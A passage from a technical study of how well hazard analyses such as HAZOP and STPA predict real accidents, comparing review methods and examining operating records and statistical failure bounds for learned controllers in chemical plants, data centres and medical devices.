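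Few of the larger accident collections record what the hazard analysis contained. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, coded 1,000 major incidents and found that an "unsatisfactory or absent" HAZOP was involved in 38 percent of them. The share fell from 60 percent for incidents between 1940 and 1969 to 27 percent for those between 2000 and 2005. It fell from 40 to 15 percent in the petroleum industry after the 1970s, but only from 45 to 43 percent in the chemical industry.

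These figures are weak evidence of how much a HAZOP misses, because the code combines plants that had a poor HAZOP with plants that had none. The Chemical Industries Association published its guide to the method only in 1977, so the obvious explanation for the earliest incidents is that the plants had no HAZOP. A fall in the share of incidents with this code could mean that teams became better at finding hazards or that more plants had a HAZOP.

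Duguid also states that an adequate HAZOP would have picked up 70 percent of the design errors in the database. This is hard to disprove, because if a plant's HAZOP missed an error, one can always conclude that the HAZOP was not adequate. Testing the claim would require defining "adequate" by things that are visible before the accident, such as the team's experience, the hours spent and the drawings used.

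Hindsight makes an analysis look better than it was, but testing it only against accidents that happened can make it look worse, because plant owners usually act on the hazards they know about. Suppose the column has 40 hazards, each equally likely to cause an accident, and the HAZOP lists 30 of them. The owner adds safeguards that cut the chance of an accident from each listed hazard to a tenth. For every 10 accidents from the unlisted hazards, there will now be 30 × 0.1 = 3 from the listed ones. An investigator who checked these 13 accidents against the list would find only 3 of them, or 23 percent, although the HAZOP had found 75 percent of the hazards.

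The same effect complicates a finding from the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates serious chemical accidents. A study of 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282, found that the most common failing was a hazard review that had missed a credible cause. This shows that such omissions can be fatal, but not that the average review omits most causes, because investigators don't visit plants where the review worked.

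### Three HAZOPs compared with a rival method

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor checked whether ordinary reviews have the same gaps. The paper compares three HAZOPs that oil and gas companies had commissioned and accepted with MacGregor's analyses of the same facilities, which used a method called Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before a PFFM meeting, the facilitator follows the process through the drawings and writes down a failure or an operator error for each component. The team then works out the consequences and adds any missing causes. MacGregor, who runs an engineering consultancy and has promoted PFFM in articles since 2004, concludes that companies should use it in all their reviews.

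| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM | HAZOP as a share of PFFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-oil facility | 62 | 93 | 67% |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 | 61% |
| Delayed coker | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |
| All three | 822 | 1,682 | 49% |

The 49 percent is the ratio of the lengths of two lists and does not measure coverage. In one section of the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP had 15 different causes and PFFM had 13. MacGregor's table reports this as 115 percent, but coverage cannot exceed 100 percent.

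For the coker, a refinery unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke, MacGregor also removed the causes that appeared in both reviews. That left 95 causes found only by the HAZOP and 1,024 found only by PFFM. The HAZOP had therefore found 446 of PFFM's 1,470 causes, or 30 percent, well below the 47 percent obtained by dividing the raw counts (688 / 1,470). PFFM had found up to 593 of the HAZOP's 688 causes, or up to 86 percent. The two counts of shared causes, 446 and 593, differ because the teams divided causes differently. For example, the HAZOP used six entries for high temperature at an air-cooled exchanger where PFFM used two.

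Each review found causes that the other missed, so neither was complete, but the causes found only by PFFM led to recommendations less often. The 95 causes found only by the HAZOP led to 27 recommendations, or one for every three or four causes. The 1,024 found only by PFFM led to 111, or one for every nine. PFFM therefore had about 11 times as many unique causes, but these led to only about four times as many recommendations.

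Some omissions in the HAZOPs were serious. The coker team did not consider fires outside the equipment and missed pumps that could overpressure other equipment if the flow was blocked. Teams also assumed that they had covered a loss of instrument air, the compressed air that moves many control valves, because they had considered each valve's failure separately. But when the air fails, many valves move at once, and the combined effect can be quite different. The coker HAZOP also left out some equipment entirely, including chemical-injection packages and the steam turbines that drive pumps. PFFM produced 29 recommendations for the omitted parts.

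MacGregor took some care to keep the comparison fair. Three experienced facilitators led the HAZOPs at three companies, and the HAZOP worksheets were not consulted while the PFFM causes were being written. In the two smaller cases, however, the PFFM method's advocate prepared its list at a desk from the drawings, while the HAZOP results came from team meetings. The HAZOP teams contributed information that was not in the drawings, such as where equipment stood and how often crews cleaned a pipeline. For a learned controller, operators might similarly contribute their knowledge of how often they override it.

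The results also do not support a single explanation of why HAZOP teams miss causes. In the heavy-oil case, the team listed 96 percent as many causes as PFFM in the first section it examined but 20 percent as many in the last. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. At the gas well, however, the figure rose from 46 percent in the first section to 90 percent in the last.

### The blind test on a coolant-injection turbine

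In all these studies, somebody knew the accidents or wanted one method to do best. A blind test removes part of the problem by giving analysts a system that has already had an accident without telling them what happened. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, arranged a blind test of several methods on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system. Thomas states the test's question in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* as "which can identify the accident?"

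The system pumps water into a boiling-water reactor in an emergency while the reactor is still at high pressure. Steam from the reactor drives a turbine, which drives the pump. When the plant's safety logic triggers the system, a steam admission valve opens. A governor valve regulates how much steam reaches the turbine. A conventional flow controller moves the governor valve to bring the water flow to the value the operator has set. The controller starts to act only when a limit switch on the admission valve sends it an enable signal.

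*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, also by Thomas, describes the event as operating experience with no component failures. A graph of turbine speed and governor-valve position marks the initiation signal at 0 percent and the enable signal at 17 percent, presumably of the admission valve's travel. Steam was probably already speeding up the turbine before the controller was enabled. Little water was flowing yet, so the controller probably called for more steam and the turbine went too fast, possibly with every part working as specified. An overspeeding turbine trips to prevent damage, and the reactor then gets no water from the pump it drives.

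The STPA began from a control diagram of this system. The diagram shows the operator's settings (automatic or manual control, and the desired flow) and the controller's inputs, including turbine speed, water flow, valve position and the enable signal. Neither of Thomas's presentations records which documents the analysts had, how much time they spent or who judged the result.

Under the hazard "equipment operated beyond limits", the analysts wrote an unsafe control action that fits the event well. In plain terms, the flow controller orders the governor valve further open during an accident when the turbine is already too fast, whatever the water flow. They then listed ways in which poor feedback could bring this about. There are about 14, in four groups:

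- The enable signal arrives when nobody needs water, for instance because of a broken limit switch or a false demand.
- The enable signal arrives late, because the limit switch is misaligned or set too high, the admission valve opens slowly, or the safety logic orders it open too late.
- The flow reading is wrong, perhaps because the sensor is faulty or because steam is passing through it instead of water.
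- The valve-position reading is wrong, for example because the sensor measures the actuator and not the valve itself.

The late enable signal is probably the closest to what happened. A switch set too high has not failed, so an analysis that covered only broken parts might have left it out.

This is better evidence than a judgement that STPA "would have" found the event, because the analysts recorded their entry without knowing of the event. But it is only one event, and a method that lists only half of such events would have an even chance of passing the same test. The analysts also listed many alternative causes, and turbine overspeed is a familiar danger that an experienced engineer might list without any particular method. The person who reported the success is a leading developer of STPA and attended a 2013 meeting on the research as a member of EPRI's delegation. The fertilizer-plant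 case mentioned earlier is also a single event reported by a developer of STPA.

### What EPRI concluded about the other methods

According to NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015), EPRI compared the strengths of six approaches and concluded that no single one was sufficient, so analysts had to combine several. That conclusion is more cautious than the heading on Thomas's slide, "STPA identified the problem". EPRI's four primary approaches were STPA, event trees (which trace what follows if each safeguard works or fails) and two forms of FMEA. The minutes report no results for any method on the turbine event, so they do not show that STPA found something the others missed. NRC has also tried STPA with its own staff.

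Some of the others might have missed it because of where a design FMEA starts. In NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), a transcript of an earlier meeting, EPRI's project manager Ray Torok explains that a design FMEA starts from the failure of a low-level component and works upwards to its effects. If no component fails, the analysis has no obvious place to start. Torok also warned that an analyst who knows how a component fails cannot tell how the failure affects the plant without knowing how the plant uses that component, and that such an analysis spends effort on many failures with no bearing on safety.

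A functional FMEA, the other form that EPRI used, starts from an unwanted effect and works back to its causes. An analyst could trace "pump does not deliver water" back to a late enable signal. A HAZOP team could find the same cause by applying "more" to turbine speed. Without results from functional FMEA and HAZOP on the same blind test, we can conclude only that STPA was sufficient on this occasion. Torok suggested using a top-down method to decide where detailed component analysis is worth the effort, which fits the later conclusion that methods should be combined.

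### What counts as a match

All of these scores depend on someone deciding that an entry and an event are the same thing. The coolant turbine has entries at three levels of detail, and each gives a different standard:

| Level | Entry | Other events that it would match |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Equipment operated beyond its limits | Nearly any damage to the system |
| Unsafe control action | Opens the governor valve further while the turbine is too fast | Most overspeed events involving the controller |
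| Loss scenario | Enable signal comes late because the limit switch is set too high | Very few |

It is reasonable to count an entry as a match if a plant owner who acted on it, knowing nothing of the event, would probably have prevented the event. Counting every entry that names the same hazard would be too generous, as with the vaguely worded entries discussed earlier. Requiring an entry to match every detail would be unfair, since no analyst can predict the date or the serial number of the switch.

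Suppose the real column has the accident simulated earlier, in which cooling is lost and one blocked sensor line gives false readings to both the network and the high-pressure trip. The analysis listed "Raises steam while condenser cooling is lost", so it correctly identified the unsafe control action and its context. But an owner could have responded to that entry by installing the same trip. Only a loss scenario that mentioned the shared line would have led the owner to add a second sensor. The analysis should therefore be scored as matching the unsafe control action but missing the loss scenario, and a study that reports a single score should state which of the two it counted.

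Because of hindsight, a judge who has just read the accident report may take the entry about steam to imply the blocked line. Suokas and Pyy noticed the related problem that methods covered management and information factors more often in general terms than in a form specific to the incident. If general coverage had counted as a full match, the 33 percent they reported for these factors would presumably have been higher.

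Poor records can cause the opposite error. Rushton and colleagues found that some companies record only items that require action. A team may have discussed loss of cooling, decided that the relief valve was adequate and recorded nothing. If the valve later fails, an investigator will count the hazard as overlooked. Rushton and colleagues therefore favour fuller records that include hazards the design already protects against.

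STPA raises a similar difficulty because the *STPA Primer* allows analysts to stop refining causes once they can identify an effective mitigation. A short entry may therefore be a sensible decision rather than an oversight. Anyone comparing it with an accident has to check whether the chosen mitigation would have worked in that accident. In the column's case, the trip on the shared line would not have worked.

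With a learned controller, investigators may also struggle to establish what the hazard analysis should have listed. There is no written rule to consult, so they would need the exact version of the network and the readings it received to replay the decision and change one reading at a time. If correcting the pressure reading changes the command, the false reading caused the action. If the plant has since retrained the network without keeping a copy of the earlier version, investigators can match the accident only to the unsafe control action and not to a loss scenario.

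### A trial with hidden defects

Waiting for accidents is a slow and dangerous way to test an analysis. Researchers can instead put known defects in a simulated plant and see which ones the analysts list. Nuclear researchers have tested predictions of human behaviour in a similar way. In a study that the NRC describes, teams using different methods predicted how operators would handle set accident situations. The researchers compared these predictions with what real crews did in the same situations in a research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

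For the column, a group that takes no part in the analysis would prepare the plant. It can change what the network learns from or what surrounds it. Four of the defects might be:

| Hidden defect | How the preparers create it | What an analyst must write to find it |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of lost cooling | Remove all cooling failures from the training runs and retrain | Training omits cooling failures, so the network may add steam |
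| No penalty for high pressure | Delete the pressure term from the reward and retrain | The reward favours purity even while pressure climbs |
| Shared sensor line | Connect the controller and the trip to one line | One blockage misleads the controller and disables the trip |
| Slow flow meter | Delay the reading by three minutes | The controller acts on an old flow reading |

Before the trial, the preparers run the column with and without each defect to confirm that the defect causes harm. This check matters most for the retrained networks, which might have learned a safe response anyway. The preparers also write down what will count as a match and seal that record.

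The analysts then receive the drawings, the training records, the reward function and perhaps the network itself. Several teams should use each method, all with the same amount of time, because results may vary more between a good and a bad team than between HAZOP and STPA. Each team hands in its list of hazards before anyone reveals the defects.

To control for hindsight, the preparers should not tell the judges which scenarios are real. They can mix 12 real scenarios with 12 decoys that sound equally plausible but that the column's design rules out. Suppose the judges match team A's list to 10 real scenarios and 8 decoys, and team B's list to 8 real scenarios and 1 decoy. Team A matches more real scenarios, but its entries are so broad that they also match two-thirds of the decoys, so team B's list is much more informative about this column.

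A trial of this kind also needs an unaltered column for comparison. Any competent team will write "raises steam while condenser cooling is lost" for a column with a steam valve, whether or not the network has that fault. The entry belongs on both lists and shows that the analysts understood the plant, but not that they detected anything in the training records. If teams with the altered column mention that cooling failures are missing from those records and teams with the normal column do not, the first group has found the defect.

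If a team finds 9 of the 12 defects, its score of 75 percent applies to defects like those 12. The preparers can plant only defects they can think of, and defects that are easy to create may also be easy to find. As with fault injection, records of real faults, including training faults that testers found in earlier networks, would make the set more realistic. The preparers should also run the teams' other entries in the simulator, because some may describe real hazards in the column that the preparers did not know about.

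## Operating records of learned controllers

Several companies have let learned controllers run working plants, one of them for more than four years. A controller in service encounters weather, worn equipment and unusual feeds that no tester selected, so analysts could use its records to confirm entries on a hazard list and find missing ones. The companies have published energy savings and product quality, but very little about how often an operator or a safety device had to intervene.

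### A butadiene column at Yokkaichi

One of the longest records comes from a distillation column that ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses to purify butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. Conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, a control-equipment company, used a simulator built from plant data to train a reinforcement-learning controller for the job.

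Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted into the control system. In January 2022 the controller began operating the valves directly, and it ran them for 35 days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. A manager at ENEOS Materials told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control, and that "no problems were observed" during a field test of almost a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C.

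The operating record is good evidence that the controller can handle routine operation of this column. It is harder to use for checking a hazard list, because the accounts do not define a "problem" and other safeguards were in place. Rule-based limits constrained the controller's commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off. The limits could have repeatedly blocked unsafe commands without anyone counting this as a problem.

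The six-month review may have produced the most useful evidence. If the controller made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would have judged 4 × 24 × 182, or about 17,500 of them. Each refusal would be a record of a command that an experienced operator thought wrong in a known plant state, and that did no harm because it never reached the valve. The published accounts don't give the number of refusals or the reasons for them.

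The times of operators' phone calls about the controller would also help in checking the hazard list. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators rang several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, and the operators later grew comfortable with it, but each call marks behaviour that surprised someone who knew the column well. An analyst could look up the level, heat supply and valve positions at the time of each call and check whether the list had an entry for that combination.

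The accounts also leave it unclear which version of the controller was running during the recorded hours. Yokogawa's 2023 release states that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new version that started in April 2022, also after a shutdown, and that Yokogawa had revised based on how the first one behaved. The two may refer to different shutdowns, but either way a reader can't tell how many of the hours belong to each version. The split matters because hours under one version are weaker evidence about its successor.

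### Refinery units at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, the refining company in the same group, developed a separate system with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021) announced a first two-day run on a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery. The system began operating that unit continuously in January 2023, with 363 sensors and nine valves, according to ENEOS (2023). ENEOS (2024) reports that it has also run a crude-oil distillation unit since January 2024, monitoring 930 sensors and adjusting 13 valves. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation.

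The crude unit's feed changes whenever the refinery switches from one crude oil to another, which could expose the network to an unfamiliar feed. ENEOS published a chart in which a key operating value stays close to its target during a switch, which is direct evidence that the controller handled that switch.

The chart would be more persuasive if ENEOS had also given the number of switches, the largest deviation in any of them and the number that operators handled themselves. If operators take over before the difficult switches, the remaining ones will look good even if the controller would have handled the difficult ones badly. ENEOS claims higher stability and efficiency than manual operation, but the releases contain no figures for overrides, trips or alarms.

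### Cooling plants with published safeguards

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that first advised operators and later directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and a program chooses the best action that satisfies a set of safety constraints. Energy savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months.

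Gamble and Gao describe the safeguards in unusual detail. The system discards actions it has low confidence in, then checks the chosen command against constraints written by the data-centre operators. The local control system checks the command again before carrying it out. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can leave AI mode at any time. Google could count all of these interventions, but the article gives no counts.

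*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not treat the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it could be a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little for a hazard analysis because the predictions come from a trained network either way, and a wrong prediction could lead to an unsafe command.

A later project applied a similar algorithm to commercial buildings and published much more. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, a building-equipment company, on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

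The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. For one of the sites, Luo and colleagues show how often it satisfied each of the 24. It did so most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. Some limits were so tight that both controllers violated them. Without the conventional controller's results, readers might blame such violations on the learned one.

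This list of constraints resembles a hazard list, and the team had the same difficulty completing it. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they struggled to list all such situations in advance. The team corrected the list during live running when it noticed that the constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, or that the conventional controller took an action that the constraints denied to the learned one.

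Both signs reveal constraints that are too strict but would not reveal a missing one, because a controller that lacks a constraint keeps running and may save more energy as a result. The corrections therefore made the list more workable but provide little evidence that it became more complete.

Luo and colleagues also report that the learned controller was automatically removed from control of the plant if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action, and that staff could switch it off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. The paper does not say how many times either happened. It also leaves the two hours after each changeover out of the energy comparison, so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other. That is sensible for measuring energy, but a hazard analyst would want data from those hours because a changeover can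 itself create dangers.

One of the controller's improvements also revealed a possible hazard. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the water had to stay at or below 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues rightly present this as an improvement, but if a technician later corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would deliver water at 47 °F until the controller adjusted. A hazard analysis could therefore include the loss scenario "the controller keeps compensating for a sensor error after a technician has corrected it", which few teams would have thought of before seeing this behaviour.

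### Power stations and newer applications

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a reinforcement-learning system that they deployed at four large coal-fired power plants in China to improve combustion. This probably does not count as closed-loop control, because operators appear to use the system's output as a reference when they adjust combustion themselves.

An advisory system can still provide good evidence about the behaviour claim if the plant records which recommendations operators refuse. The plant would also have to record which limit, if any, each recommendation threatened. In training, *DeepThermal* combines penalties for violating load, pressure and temperature limits into a single weighted cost, so a log of that cost alone would not be enough to distinguish them.

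Nuclear plants are further behind in using learned controllers. *Possibilities of reinforcement learning for nuclear power plants* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found little research on reinforcement learning in nuclear plants and looked to coal, wind and power grids for lessons. The learned nuclear controllers described earlier all ran on simulated plants. *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Chemical Processing, 2025) mentions newer uses of Yokogawa's algorithm in steam management and in food and drink fermentation, where the reported benefits are again savings in energy and time.

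For the plants where a learned controller has acted directly, the published record of interventions is short:

| Plant | What could intervene | Published number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Butadiene column, Yokkaichi | Rule-based limits, interlocks, operators | No manual takeover in the first 840 hours; no figures for the limits or interlocks |
| Two refinery units, Kawasaki | Not described | None |
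| Google data centres | Two checks on each command, automatic failover, operators | None |
| Two commercial buildings | Automatic handback, staff of either company | None, though the paper charts how often the controller met each limit |

### Clinical records as a contrast

Medicine has richer public records, because US manufacturers must report harm from their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and researchers can obtain data from clinical trials. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022) used both sources to build and check a simulation of the artificial pancreas discussed earlier, again with conventional controllers.

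One study found 48 recalls of glucose monitors and 44 of insulin pumps in FDA databases for 2012 to 2021, along with about 2.7 million reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It sorted 30 recall records under three kinds of fault from earlier fault-injection tests (zeroed, frozen and shifted values). An analyst would check whether such a scheme is complete by looking for recalls that fit none of the three.

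They then compared the testbed with a six-month trial of 168 patients. To check the simulated patients, they chose five real ones at random, fitted the model to ten days of data from each, and replayed the insulin doses recorded in the trial. In the example they show, simulated glucose followed the real readings for six hours and diverged from them over the next six. They attribute the divergence to meals and activity that the simulation could not predict.

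The testbed has two patient simulators. Glucosym reproduced the very high and very low glucose values seen in the trial fairly well. UVA-Padova produced too few of them, although the FDA accepts it as a substitute for some preclinical tests. This is probably because its more complex model is harder to fit to an individual patient. For a hazard analysis, accuracy matters most at these extremes because that is where patients come to harm.

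The researchers also fed real glucose readings to the testbed's controllers and compared the resulting doses with those the pumps had given. For OpenAPS, a controller that some patients use at home, they report a mean squared error of 0.00397 and call the match reasonable. The square root of that error is 0.063, and the average dose in the trial was 0.061. If both figures are in the same units, the typical difference was about as large as the average dose. Some difference is legitimate because OpenAPS uses a different algorithm from the trial's pumps. The second controller, which gives a steady background dose plus extra insulin at meals, matched the pumps in the trial's control group far better, with a typical difference of about 4 percent of the average dose.

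Finally, they connected controllers and simulated patients in a closed loop:

| Share of time with glucose | Clinical trial | OpenAPS with Glucosym | Background-and-meal dosing with UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL | 66.18% | 93.49% | 79.46% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 32.07% | 3.95% | 20.16% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.75% | 2.56% | 0.05% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.33% | 0.12% | 0.02% |

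The simulation results do not closely match the trial's. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel interpret the simulation's higher shares in the target range as a sign of better controllers, but the simulated patients may just have been easier to treat. The figures cannot separate the two explanations because both the patients and the controller changed between the trial and the simulation. Running the trial's algorithm on the simulated patients would help show whether they were easier to treat.

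Whatever the cause, glucose below 54 mg/dL was about one-sixteenth as common in the second simulation as in the trial. An estimate of the danger to real patients based on that simulation alone could be badly wrong. The discrepancy can be seen by comparing the simulation with the trial's records, but outsiders have no comparable records for checking a simulator of the Yokkaichi column.

### How an incident report can hide a learned controller

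People could overlook a learned controller's mistakes even in a field with good reporting. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel list eight example recalls with the FDA's determined cause for each. The FDA attributed five to "software design", including the recall of a glucose meter that switched itself off when its log held a multiple of 256 results. If a learned controller gave too much insulin because its training data lacked some kind of patient, the recall might well have the same label, and someone searching the listed causes for learned controllers would not find it.

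A process plant's report could obscure the controller's role in other ways. Suppose the column's cooling-water pump stops, the learned controller increases the steam, and the relief valve opens. A form with a field for failed equipment would lead the investigator to name the pump. The controller would not count as failed equipment, because all its parts worked and it acted as it was trained to. Similarly, the reactor-pump turbine described earlier ran too fast without any component failing.

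The writer of an accident report may not know that the controller is a neural network. Plant staff may know it by a product name or as "the optimiser", so a search of an accident database for "neural network" or "AI" could miss the report. An empty search result would be weak evidence that learned controllers have caused no accidents. The database would also lack many of the most useful events, because nothing reportable happens when an operator switches the controller off in time.

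A few extra questions on the form would fix most of this. The investigator needs to know whether a learned controller was active before the event, which version was running, what it last commanded, and whether a person or another system overrode it.

### Which records would test a hazard list

The owner of the column could collect much better evidence than an accident database provides. Four kinds of event are worth logging:

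| Event | Example from the column | What the analysts do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A listed unsafe context occurs | Cooling water stops for four minutes and the controller cuts steam | Keep the entry and add the event as evidence about this version |
| A limit blocks a command | The controller asks for more steam at 2.6 bar without cooling | Mark the behaviour claim as confirmed and look for the cause in the training |
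| An operator overrides the controller | The operator takes over as the liquid level falls after a feed change | Match the reason to an entry or write a new one |
| The controller surprises staff without causing harm | The steam valve swings back and forth on cold nights | Recreate the state in a simulator and add an entry if it is dangerous |

The first kind is easy to neglect, because a listed context may occur and end without anyone needing to act. Analysts need a count of it to judge the others. If the controller raised steam during two cooling failures, they need to know whether there were two failures in all or fifty. Each entry on an STPA list names its context, so the plant's computer can monitor for it, for instance by starting a detailed recording whenever cooling-water flow falls below a set value. Total running hours are a poor substitute for this count, since a year of operation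 might include only a few minutes without cooling.

For overrides, the reason matters more than the number. Suppose operators took over from the column's controller 40 times in a year:

- 14 times for planned maintenance;
- 17 times because of behaviour that matches an entry on the list;
- 6 times because of a command that later proved harmless;
- 3 times because of behaviour that matches no entry.

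The last three show that the hazard list has a gap, but without the recorded reasons they would look the same as the other 37. A menu of reasons copied from the hazard list can also hide the gap, because an operator in a hurry will pick the closest entry. The menu needs an "other" option and a line for the operator's own words.

Surprises are harder to collect because people stop noticing behaviour once they are used to it, as the operators at Yokkaichi may have done. A computer can help by calculating what the old controller would have done in the same state and flagging large differences. Luo and colleagues regularly made such comparisons to check that their controller was working properly. A difference may be harmless or even beneficial. Google's controller surprised operators by making colder water than usual in winter, which saved energy. The analyst should ask how cold the water could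 safely get and whether any constraint would keep the controller from going below that temperature.

When an event leads to a new entry, the analysts should go back through the old records. Suppose an operator takes over because the controller raised steam while the feed was cold and the flow meter was slow. The analysts add that context to the list, force it in the simulator to see whether it is dangerous, and then search the past year's records for it. They might find a dozen earlier cases that nobody had remarked on, which would show how the controller usually behaves in that state and how close the column had come to its limit.

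### What early intervention hides

When operators or safety devices intervene before harm occurs, the operating record does not include what the controller would have done next. Suppose the column's cooling fails and the controller raises steam, as in the earlier simulator runs. An alert operator takes over after three minutes, when the pressure is 1.95 bar, and cuts the steam. The log then contains one manual takeover and a small rise in pressure, well below the trip setting of 3.0 bar.

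If the operator had waited, the controller might have cut the steam itself a minute later. It might instead have kept raising steam until the trip acted or, if the trip failed, until the vessel reached its limit. Because the operator stepped in, the log is the same whichever of the three would have happened. An excellent crew can therefore keep a poor controller's record free of trips.

To find out what a controller would have done without a takeover, the owner can save the state of the plant and the controller at the moment of each takeover, load both into a simulator and let the controller continue. This is safer than telling operators to wait before taking over, which no owner should do to collect evidence. The result is only as good as the simulator, but it concerns a situation that really arose. Letting the controller keep calculating commands after the takeover, without connecting them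 to the valves, is less informative. Only the first command or two show what it would have done, because later ones respond to a plant that the operator is controlling.

The log should also store each command as the controller sent it, before any limit changed it. This record matters for retraining as well as for the hazard analysis. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day on data from the plant, and the building's own control system could alter a command before passing it to the equipment. They report no harm from this combination, but it could cause harm in the column. Suppose the controller commands more steam without cooling, a limit holds the steam down, and the pressure rises only slowly. If the training data pair the command the controller sent with the pressure that followed, the next version will learn that raising steam without cooling does little harm. It would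 then be more likely to send that command, and the plant would depend more on the limit.

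## Statistical estimates from failure-free hours and repeated discoveries

Several of the operating records described above cover many hours without a failure. An engineer can use such a record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Related methods estimate how many hazards a list omits, or how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. These methods rest on assumptions that often fail for a learned controller, especially one that engineers retrain.

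### The limit from hours without an event

Suppose dangerous events on the column occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of no event in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). A high rate makes a long clean record improbable, so the engineer looks for the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, which gives λ = (ln 20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

This is the 95 percent upper limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the limit, because calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the rate.

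| Record without an event | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 840 hours, as in the first run at Yokkaichi | 31 events a year |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 3 events a year |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 1 event in 100,000 hours |

The 840 hours rule out a controller that needs a takeover every week, but not one that needs a takeover every 12 days. The target in the last row is not extreme, since one event in 100,000 hours is about one in 11 years. For a target of one in 100 million hours, the failure-free record would have to last 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, *IEC 61508*, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recognises that such levels are very hard to demonstrate by testing.

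The statistical limit applies only to events that someone would have recorded. For the 840 hours at Yokkaichi, it covers manual takeovers but not commands that the rule-based limits blocked. A year without overpressure is evidence about the column together with its trip and operators, not about the network alone.

### The limit from a number of test runs

For test runs, the tester replaces hours with trials. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 for 20 runs gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14 percent. If one of the 20 runs fails, the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure:

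(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 22 percent.

Senczyszyn and colleagues obtained the second result for their drone at 4.5 m/s, the highest wind they considered safe, so their tests do not rule out a failure rate of one flight in five at that speed. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure.

A tester who knows how often a dangerous context occurs can use the formula to set an upper limit on how often it leads to an event. Suppose the column's cooling fails twice a year, and the network has handled 20 simulated cooling failures that vary as the real ones do. It mishandles at most 14 percent of them, so the limit is 2 × 0.14 = 0.28 events a year. A year of operation without an event would give a much higher limit of 3 events a year. Twenty well-chosen runs can therefore be stronger evidence about a listed hazard than a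 year of operation, if the simulator is accurate. The runs provide no evidence about unlisted hazards, which could have caused an event during the year of operation.

The runs also have to differ, because 20 repeats of a deterministic run count as one test. Real events are few, too. If the plant has had four cooling failures and the network handled them all, the upper limit on the probability that it mishandles a cooling failure is still 53 percent.

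### How retraining and other changes shorten the record

The 3/*T* formula assumes one controller under stable conditions. Suppose the column has run for a year without an event, which gives a limit of 3 a year. A strict engineer would count only the hours that still match the present controller and conditions:

| Change | Hours that still count | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrained the network after ten months | 1,460 | 18 events a year |
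| The column switches entirely to a heavy feed that it had processed for 5% of the year | 438 | 60 events a year |
| Operators raise the maximum load by 10% | None at the new load | No limit |

Under this rule, the cooling controller that Luo and colleagues retrained every day could never accumulate more than 24 hours of operating experience. A day without an event gives an upper limit of three events a day, which is too high to be useful.

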